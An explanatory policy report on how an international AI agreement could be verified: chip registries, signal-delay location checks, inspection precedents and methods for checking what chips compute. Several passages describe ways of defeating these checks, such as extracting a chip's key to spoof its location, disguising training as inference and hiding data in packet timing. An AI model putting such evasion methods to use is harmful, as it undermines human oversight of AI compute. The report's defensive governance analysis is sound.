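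Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips, and their owners broke no international agreement by buying them. A future agreement could therefore offer an amnesty that lets owners register chips without explaining how they got them. This would persuade companies that only want to keep using their hardware to register it, but not a government that wanted a hidden reserve.

Chips sold before a registry opens make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power as companies buy new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired old chips, a registry of new chips alone would cover 60% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 84% after two. But 32,000 of the unregistered chips could still do the same forbidden run. Opening the registry later would leave more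 chips unregistered.

### How signal delay can show where a chip is

A registry lists where a chip should be. Location verification is a way to check this without sending anyone. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes one popular method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long this took. Because a signal has a maximum speed,

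maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A cautious inspectorate would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in case the operator uses radio links. The limit is then 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

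Timing a chip's replies to a server gives only an upper limit on the distance between them, because cables follow indirect routes, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond. At fibre speed, every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible radius, so a slow reply could come from a chip in the next building or on another continent. Using several landmark servers can narrow the location to where their circles overlap, but Scher and Thiergart still describe the precision as relatively low.

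An operator can only add delay to a chip's reply, so a relay in Singapore that forwarded the message to a chip in Shenzhen would answer too late. To defeat the check, someone would have to extract the chip's private key and put it in a cheap device near the landmark server. The device could then answer for a chip anywhere in the world.

Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a capable state. They expect that a more secure chip would take at least two years to develop. A quicker option is to put a small secure processor next to an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Inspectors would still have to find the old chips first, so retrofitting does not solve the registry's problem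 with existing stock.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot reply, so a missing reply may mean a fault, a power cut or a theft. The inspectorate would need a deadline after which a missing reply triggers a visit.

Export controls also require less precise information about chip locations than an AI agreement would. The United States mainly wants to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country. Under an agreement between the United States and China, both countries would legally hold millions of chips, and inspectors would need to know whether each one was at its declared site. A landmark server inside the data centre would help, since a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 10 km, given the speed of signals in fibre. For this to work, the chip would have to sign its reply very quickly, and the inspectorate would have to protect the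 server from the host.

### Nvidia's tracking software

The closest thing in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, an optional service for data centre operators that Nvidia announced in December 2025. Nvidia says the customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, which reports the chips' power use, temperature and condition. Each chip also signs a description of its configuration, which a remote Nvidia service compares with the expected values every day. These signed checks work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The reports also include network delays, which Nvidia can use to check the chips' location, according to the Vietnamese outlet CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

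On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. The US Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips.

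This is useful evidence that chip makers can remotely check a large number of chips, but it falls far short of safeguards. A smuggler can remove the program, in which case the sign of theft is that a chip on Nvidia's list has stopped reporting. Nvidia has an interest in keeping its customers, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for operators that refuse.

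### The Chip Security Act and China's objections

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require checks of this kind, through location tracking or inventory monitoring, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

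The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept two alternatives to signal delay for meeting the requirement: regular on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep the chips under their own control. The final text may differ.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although it does not show that a determined state could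 not defeat the checks.

China, by contrast, objects on security grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it would not require anything that could disable a chip. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page, quotes a clause under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

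That clause does not fully resolve China's concern. Fleet Intelligence sends data about a customer's machines to an American company, and American officials can use the results. China would have little reason to accept this as neutral evidence, just as the United States would be unlikely to trust a similar system from Huawei. An international version would need landmark servers that neither side controls, and both governments would have to examine the chip designs and software for hidden access. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a secure chip would take at least two years, including this mutual testing. Until then, they argue, inspectors would have to visit data centres and count the chips in person.

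## How on-site inspection works and how it protects secrets

Inspectors can count chips in person only if the host government lets them into the building. Treaties therefore specify how much notice inspectors must give, where they may go and what the host may keep out of sight. These rules depend heavily on whether the visit is routine or prompted by a suspected violation.

### A routine nuclear inspection

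Most IAEA inspections are routine visits to declared facilities. The standard safeguards agreement requires 24 hours' notice at fuel plants and sealed stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The IAEA may make some visits unannounced.

IAEA inspectors first compare the plant's records with the reports the state has sent to the agency. They then pick items at random, count them, measure some of them and may take samples for a laboratory. They are not allowed to operate the plant's equipment, so they ask the staff to do it. Afterwards the IAEA tells the state what it found, but it normally publishes only a general conclusion for each state once a year.

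Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container since the last inspection, but does not prevent them from opening it. One type uses a loop of optical fibre. Closing the seal cuts some of the strands at random, and the light that passes through the rest forms a pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it at the next visit. Cameras in tamper-indicating housings record what happens around the sealed items. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

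### Inspections that go beyond the routine

| Type | Reason for the visit | Notice | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection (IAEA) | Regular check of declared material | 24 hours or a week, sometimes none | Agreed points in declared facilities |
| Complementary access (IAEA, Additional Protocol) | A question about a declaration, or a check for undeclared work | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | Anywhere on a nuclear site, other declared places, and some undeclared places for environmental samples |
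| Special inspection (IAEA) | The IAEA considers the state's information inadequate | No fixed period, after consultation with the state | Places outside the routine, including undeclared ones |
| Challenge inspection (OPCW) | One state suspects another | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Any place under the suspected state's control |

The IAEA can use complementary access regularly because doing so does not require it to accuse anyone. Special inspections are much more confrontational. The IAEA has tried them only twice, in Romania in 1992 at the new government's invitation, and in North Korea in 1993, where the government refused.

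A challenge inspection starts when one party to the Chemical Weapons Convention names a suspect site in another. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour from a council of 51. An AI agreement would have to choose between these rules, and the chemical weapons rule makes it much harder for a suspect state's allies to block an inspection.

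The host must monitor vehicles leaving the site from 12 hours after the inspection team lands. It can negotiate over access for longer, but it must let the team in within 108 hours of landing. Including the minimum 12 hours' notice, the host may have five days to prepare. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

During this time the host can use managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the treaty's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a banned substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of rooms at random instead of visiting all of them. If it refuses full access to a place, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

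### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No party has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) says that states do not use the procedure when a violator has a great power as its patron. The patron would need 30 other votes to block an inspection in the council, so if the paper is right, the patron must deter the accuser in some other way, for example by threatening the accuser's trade or security.

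Other reasons are plausible, although governments rarely explain why they did not act. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the host cleans up within five days, the accuser will have helped it obtain a favourable report. The accused state can also request an inspection in return. A less hostile option is to ask another party to explain a suspicious activity, which it must do within ten days.

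Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in computing activity automatically trigger AI inspections, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would avoid much of the political friction of requesting an inspection. But the parties would argue over what counts as an anomaly, and frequent false alarms could discredit the system. Something like the IAEA's complementary access, which the inspectorate can start on its own authority without alleging a violation, seems safer because it is already in use.

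### How the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other

For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left through its gate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the inspectors were looking for the banned SS-20. Article III of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) supports this, since it lists the SS-20 among the missiles to be eliminated. Article VI made the inspectors' job difficult because it let a party keep making a different missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one.

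The Votkinsk factory made such a missile, the SS-25, and shipped each one in a closed canister. Inspectors had to make sure that none of the canisters held an SS-20. They measured vehicles and canisters, X-rayed part of the contents and had the right to look inside a few canisters each year. They could not rely on the neutron measurements used at missile bases, because missiles left the factory without warheads.

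In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had once made the relevant missiles. The treaty named this plant because the United States had no factory like Votkinsk. The Soviet Union probably learned much less from its post than the United States did, but the arrangement was reciprocal. An AI agreement may need similar concessions if one country has more large clusters than the other.

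Gate monitoring would suit chip factories, where every product has to leave through a few exits. Inspectors and hosts would also live alongside each other for years. At Votkinsk this led to lasting friendships and some marriages, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Such contact can make disputes easier to settle, but it is also a reason to rotate inspectors.

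The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty set annual quotas for short-notice inspections. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. New START, the separate treaty on strategic weapons, allowed 18 a year, with ten for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers and eight for sites with only non-deployed equipment. Inspectors named the site after they had landed, so the host had to keep all its sites ready for inspection.

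At a missile base, New START inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could first cover the warheads, which hid their design but not their number. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

A quota on inspections limits disruption but also lowers the chance of catching a violation. If a country had 200 covered clusters and inspectors chose 18 at random each year, any one site would have a 9% chance of a visit that year. Inspectors would do better if they could use power records or satellite images to choose sites.

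### Which treaties use international inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties to inspect each other, and 4.9% relied on an international institution. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

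From this they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, with continuous remote monitoring as the main method and site visits as a backstop. This seems sensible, but the data give it only limited support. The 4.9% is at most four of the 99 mechanisms, so the tenfold difference between the two kinds of treaty rests on very few cases. Mechanisms in the same treaty are also not independent, and many of the best-known bilateral treaties involve the same two countries. The counts show what negotiators agreed to, not whether it worked. And if the first AI agreement is between the United States and China alone, the historical pattern suggests that the two countries would carry out the inspections themselves.

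### Staff and cost

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024. Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 activities in 191 states for 2025. In 2023, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such locations, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, or about 11 days per location.

*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the number of inspectors at about 800. Each would then average fewer than 18 days on site per year, so the figure probably includes many people who work mainly in Vienna. The article also says that the United States and China account for 45% of the annual budget, "roughly $250 million". That amount is more plausibly their combined share than the whole budget, since the IAEA's regular budget has exceeded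 €400 million in recent years. The total would then be about $555 million. Safeguards take somewhat more than a third of the regular budget.

Both countries have been paying late, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned in June 2026 that the agency might become unable to meet its legal obligations. According to Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, the State Department describes the two affected agencies as directly advancing American security. An AI inspectorate that depended on the same two governments for nearly half its income would face the same risk. It could reduce that risk by charging a fee on each registered chip or holding a year's budget in reserve.

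In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimates that the direct cost of AI inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The estimate covers only large-scale AI development in data centres and excludes the research needed to build secure monitoring hardware.

Salaries could be a bigger problem for recruiting inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years of service, so it loses experienced staff.

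A data centre technician can check serial numbers and seals without knowing how to train a frontier model. The inspectorate would need expensive engineers mainly to design monitoring devices and interpret their results. Paying 50 of them $1 million a year each would cost $50 million annually. Major powers could afford that, but such salaries would be hard to fit into a UN-style pay scale. Governments could lend their own experts instead, although other parties might doubt their independence. Former company engineers would raise a similar concern if they expected to return to the industry.

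### An inspection of an AI data centre

No international inspector has yet made such a visit, so this section adapts nuclear inspection methods to the earlier example of a site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers.

The team would first compare the site with the declared building plans. It would walk through every hall, look for rooms missing from the plans, and check that the transformers and cooling equipment matched the declared number of chips. The earlier 128 MW estimate covers only the servers, so inspectors would need to know how much power the operator uses for cooling and other equipment. Madden explains in *Viewpoint* that the nuclear industry can make inspections easier by considering safeguards when it designs a plant. A data centre could likewise include camera mounts, a locked room for the inspectorate's equipment and only a few places where cables enter the building.

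Next, inspectors would check the sample of about 300 chips calculated earlier. Printed serial numbers can be hard to read because a chip in a running server sits under a heat sink. Opening 300 servers would also interrupt work on 2.4% of the site. Inspectors could work faster by connecting a trusted device, having most of the chips prove their identity with their private keys, and opening only a few dozen servers to confirm that the hardware is real.

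With 24 hours' notice of an inspection, an operator could replace missing servers with servers from another site. The 125 servers that hold 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes, which one lorry can carry. Inspectors could prevent such a substitution by watching the loading docks from the moment they give notice.

Seals would be harder to use than in a nuclear store. With four servers to a rack, the site would have 3,125 racks, and one seal on each would equal about 13% of all the seals the IAEA verified in 2025. Technicians would also have to break seals often to reach failed chips. In the earlier accounting example, the operator scrapped 1,500 chips in a year, or about four a day. It may be more practical to seal storage rooms, spare equipment and unused network ports, and to let technicians open working racks in view of a camera.

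Finally, inspectors would trace the cables. They would compare the links between racks with the declared network and check every fibre that leaves the building, since an undeclared link could join the site to another cluster. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that copy the data chips exchange. Inspectors would have to confirm that no cable bypassed a tap and that nobody had altered the taps. To build confidence in such equipment, the host could choose one of two identical devices to install, and both sides could take the other apart.

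Inspectors could also interview staff, which Baker and colleagues describe as relatively simple and well precedented. Interviews would be less useful the better people involved in a violation can lie. The team would then give the operator a draft list of mismatches to correct or explain before it filed its report. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the inspectorate would have to revise its procedures much more often than chemical inspectors do.

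### What could leak and how to protect it

The most valuable secret in a data centre is the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive small enough to hide in a pocket. Inspectors could also learn a company's methods from code on a screen or from the layout of its network. Labels on racks might identify customers. Some halls may run military or intelligence work. A detailed plan of the building would help an enemy attack it. The host would also worry that an inspector might leave behind a device that steals data later.

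Baker argues that states have managed comparable risks before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Some governments also allowed inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive items. These precedents are more encouraging for disclosing locations than for protecting models, because someone who gets access to model weights can take a working copy, while an inspector standing beside a covered warhead cannot. Baker accepts that AI inspections need secure, privacy-preserving methods, and says developing them requires substantial preparation.

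Managed access could remove many of the simpler risks. The host would turn off screens, cover customer names and escort inspectors along an agreed route. Inspectors would leave their phones outside and use only equipment that both sides had examined. A device that checks a chip's identity could show only "match" or "no match", and it would not need to read the chip's memory. Inspectors would not need an account on the cluster.

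Military halls are more difficult, because exempting them would let a host use secrecy to hide a forbidden training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on alternative evidence offers a compromise. If inspectors cannot enter a hall, they could measure its power supply from outside, check that no fast cables connect it to other halls, and count chips as they enter and leave. They could then estimate an upper limit on the hall's computing power without learning what the hall is used for.

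The 1987 missile treaty set a precedent for checking a site without entering it. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base within six hours and keep the missiles in view of satellites until twelve hours after the request. AI chips are too small to identify by satellite, but a host could agree to switch off a hall at a time the inspectors choose, so they can see how much of the site's power that hall uses.

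Both sides would also have to trust that the host will let inspectors return. In September 2026, Grossi said the IAEA had carried out only one field inspection in Iran in more than six months, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*.

### Site checks under US export rules

The US Commerce Department's end-use checks are the closest existing practice to AI site inspection. Officials visit foreign buyers either before Commerce grants an export licence or after delivery, when they confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In recent years Commerce has made more than a thousand checks a year across all kinds of controlled goods, but in 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad.

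These visits need the host country's cooperation. China's commerce ministry, for example, arranges them and sends its own staff along. Under a 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, the US Commerce Department can put the company on a list that restricts its access to American goods. After another 60 days, it can move the company to a stricter list. An AI agreement could also set a fixed deadline, since an inspectorate without one could spend months negotiating over a single visit.

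In September 2024 Commerce also created a programme for foreign data centres. Approved operators could import advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but had to accept reporting duties and on-site reviews by American officials in return. A broader rule in January 2025 reorganised the programme, but Commerce announced in May that it would rescind that rule. It has since attached conditions to individual deals. In November 2025, for example, it let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

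These checks show that some foreign operators will accept visits in exchange for chips. The United States can demand these visits because it controls the chip supply, and it accepts no similar visits to its own data centres. It could not expect China to open its largest clusters on those terms, particularly if they contained Chinese chips.

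## How an inspector could check what the chips are computing

Even after counting every chip at a site, an inspector does not know whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Finding out requires workload verification, which means checking what the chips are computing. This would be fairly easy if the operator handed over its model, data and code, but those are the secrets it most wants to protect.

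During inference, data pass through the model in one direction, called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Some methods detect these extra steps from outside the chip, while others test the operator's account of what it ran. No international inspectorate uses these methods yet, although some treaties drafted by researchers would depend on them.

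| Method | What is recorded | What inspectors check | What stays secret | Main cost | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Hashes of model snapshots | Whether re-running a stretch of training gives the next snapshot | Model and data, if the re-run is in a closed facility | Storage and re-running | Research |
| Recomputation | Hashes of network traffic | Whether a random sample gives the same outputs again | Everything except the verdict | Taps, storage and spare chips | Working draft, with prototypes of some parts |
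| Attestation | A signed statement from the chip | Whether the software and model are approved ones | Weights and prompts | Low on chips that support it | In commercial use |
| Link limits | Cables and network settings | Whether any link is too fast | All data on the chips | Less flexibility for the operator | Proposal |
| Physical sensors | Power or current | Whether the pattern fits the declared work | Most details of the model | Probes and guards | Laboratory tests and simulations |
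| Cryptographic proof | A commitment to the weights and a proof for each chosen output | Whether the proof is valid | Weights | 70 to 95 times the GPU time | Open-source prototype for inference |

### Training records

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training records. Each chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short string calculated from data. Changing even one bit of the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The developer would keep the full snapshots of the model, along with the training data and settings. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which declared run had produced them.

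Inspectors check a snapshot by restarting the training from the previous one and comparing the result with the snapshot. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days and saves a snapshot every hour, for a total of 2,160. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the snapshots take up about 4.3 petabytes, not counting the optimiser's data, which inspectors also need. A test facility with 1,000 chips would take about 100 hours to re-run one hour of this training. Inspectors could therefore check only a few intervals, but the developer would not know in advance which ones they would choose.

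The hashes have to come from a source the developer cannot tamper with. If the developer supplied them, it could present honest records of a permitted run and leave out a forbidden one. Shavit proposed that the chips record the hashes, but a capable state could probably break the security of existing chips, so later proposals often move the recording to devices outside the chips.

Other researchers want to replace the re-run with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the secret data in it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to training and reports tests on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. For a challenge covering 512 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), generating the proof took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. Checking a proof took less than half a second. At the speed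 measured for the largest model, proving a training run on ten trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years on the same hardware, so the method is practical only for small samples.

Methods for producing evidence about inference are more developed than those for training. In May 2026, the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted the AViD workshop on verifying AI development for more than 100 researchers and engineers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods, and lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

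### Re-running a random sample

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft of a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. It would work as follows:

1. A network tap copies all the data that enter or leave a group of servers. It hashes the data and sends the inspectorate only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
2. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data into a closed facility on its own site and states which model and settings produced them.
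3. Computers in the facility hash the data again, to make sure the operator has not changed them, and re-run the computation.
4. If the outputs match and the work is permitted, the facility reports only that those hashes passed.

If a fraction q of the recorded work is false and inspectors check k independent random samples, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)^k

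The results are much the same as for missing chips. If 1% of the work is false, inspectors who check 300 samples have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false sample. If only 0.1% is false, they need about 3,000 samples for the same chance.

A forbidden run can be much easier to find than one would expect from these figures, because it needs many chips. A run on 32,000 of a site's 100,000 chips makes up 32% of the work, so ten samples give a 98% chance of detecting it. If the operator uses only 320 chips, the number allowed by the stricter standard described earlier, ten samples a day for 90 days still give a 94% chance of detecting the run.

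These calculations assume that the samples come from a complete record of what the chips did. If an operator reported its inference honestly but left its training out of the record, every sample would pass. Inspectors should therefore pick a chip and a time, and ask what that chip was doing. If the operator says it was idle, power meter readings could show otherwise. Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed another check at the AViD workshop. It would require proof of what the chips' memory contains or proof that it has been erased, which would leave little room for a hidden model.

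The taps can also make a hidden run less useful by stopping its results from leaving the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that would remove messages an operator had hidden in the timing of signals or the headers of data packets. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying a model out on a drive.

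#### How both sides could trust the facility

The operator worries that the closed facility will leak its model, and the inspectorate worries that the facility will approve false records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* advises against trying to solve this by building a computer that both sides trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

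Each side would bring its own computer, and a result would leave the facility only if both computers agreed. The parts that both sides had to trust would be simple optical ones that each side could take apart, such as fused glass fibres that split a light signal in two. Fast commercial chips would re-run the model without receiving the output the operator had claimed, so a compromised chip could not pass the test by repeating it.

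Even this arrangement can leak a little information, because someone could rig a computer to disagree deliberately, and each disagreement would reveal one bit. The parties would have to set together how many disagreements to tolerate before they investigate.

#### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

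An AI chip adds huge quantities of numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the chip is handling. Changing the order can slightly change how the result is rounded. If two possible next tokens (words or parts of words) have almost the same score, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be different too. The problem is worse in many recent models because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some parts of the network, and a small rounding difference can change which parts are used.

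Inspectors could accept outputs that nearly match, but this would give an operator some room to cheat undetected. They could also require the operator to fix the order of additions. *Verde* (2025) does this, and according to the working draft it gets identical results on several kinds of Nvidia chip by using 32-bit numbers. Frontier models usually run on shorter numbers, which are faster, so having to use 32-bit numbers for all its work would slow an operator down. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that also handles outputs that don't match exactly.

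*Verde* reduces the computation needed to settle a dispute. When two computers disagree about the result of a long computation, a referee compares hashes of their intermediate results at the midpoint, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a computation with a million steps, the referee makes about 20 comparisons and then re-runs only one step.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach in which the operator commits to a record of the whole computation and the checker opens only a few randomly chosen paths through it. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a small language model, this cut the time to produce evidence from minutes to milliseconds. The evidence is weaker than a full proof because a small error can fall outside the sampled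 paths.

#### Cost and deterrence

The targets in the working draft are a total system cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%, and installation within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the full system to test these targets.

Inference is easier to check than training. An inspector can tap the network links into and out of a group of a few hundred chips, because the heaviest traffic stays inside the group. A large training run exchanges much more data across many groups, so the inspector would have to tap the links into and out of the whole cluster or use taps that can handle the traffic on some of its fastest links.

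The draft argues that inspectors do not need perfect detection to deter a state that wants to hide its cheating. The state has no reason to cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 95% chance of detection, the loss only has to be slightly larger than the gain, but with a 10% chance it has to be more than ten times as large. This argument works only if other states believe the evidence. Faulty memory in an honest system can also cause a mismatch, so the parties would need to measure how often honest systems fail before relying on the results.

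### Attestation by security hardware

Some AI chips can report what software they have loaded, a process called attestation. The chip calculates a hash of its loaded software and model and signs it with its private key. An inspector then compares this hash with that of an approved version. The inspector receives only the signed hash, not the weights or the customers' prompts. Ansari rates the use of attestation for inference as near-term, whereas a hardware-backed certificate for every output still needs research and development.

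In an August 2026 pilot, attestation allowed the auditing group AVERI to test Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, without revealing Google's own secrets to the testers. Outside testers normally send their prompts through the developer's own service, where the developer can read them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the arrangement still relied on Google at some points. The pilot is therefore better evidence that attestation can work between a willing company and its auditor than that it can work for inspecting a state that wants to cheat.

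An inspector who relies on attestation has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages its keys. This raises the same problem between the United States and China as tracking software does. Washington might trust the maker of Nvidia chips in China, but the operator would have years of physical access to extract the keys.

*AViD Workshop 2026* confirms that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Sealed enclosures and cameras could make physical attacks harder but would not help with distrust of the maker.

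It would be much simpler for both sides to set up the chips together. *notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly configure each one to run a known model. Each government could then rely on what its own technician saw. This might work for a limited stock of chips during a pause in AI development, but it seems much less likely that either country would move most of its computing power abroad.

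### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors would need to know less about what a cluster is computing if it were poorly suited to training. Scher and Thiergart examined limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips as one way to achieve this. Chips within a group would keep their fast connections, so each group could still run a large model for customers.

Suppose the limit is one gigabit, or 125 megabytes, per second for each group. At four bytes per token, a group that produces a million tokens per second needs to send only about 4 megabytes per second. To train one model together, however, the groups would have to exchange an update for every weight. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, each exchange would involve sending 2 terabytes and take almost four and a half hours. A 90-day training run would have time for fewer than 500 exchanges, whereas conventional training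 of a large model needs at least tens of thousands.

The limit becomes less effective if developers learn to train with less communication. If they cut the traffic by a factor of 100, almost 50,000 exchanges would fit into the 90 days. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit, but this would also slow permitted work. Loading a one-terabyte model into a group already takes more than two hours at 125 megabytes per second.

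Each group could also train models on its own. At the speeds used earlier, 256 H100s running for 90 days provide about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. That is too little to train a new frontier model, but it may be enough to modify an existing one in ways the agreement forbids.

Inspectors would only have to check cables and network settings, so they would learn almost nothing about the model. But the method depends on training and inference having different needs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may stop being reliable as the two become more alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training run consists of inference.

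### Physical sensors

A chip's power draw changes with the work it does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because it causes a brief drop in power.

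Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88% for the most difficult one, depending on the model. An additional rule raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might not work as well against a new one.

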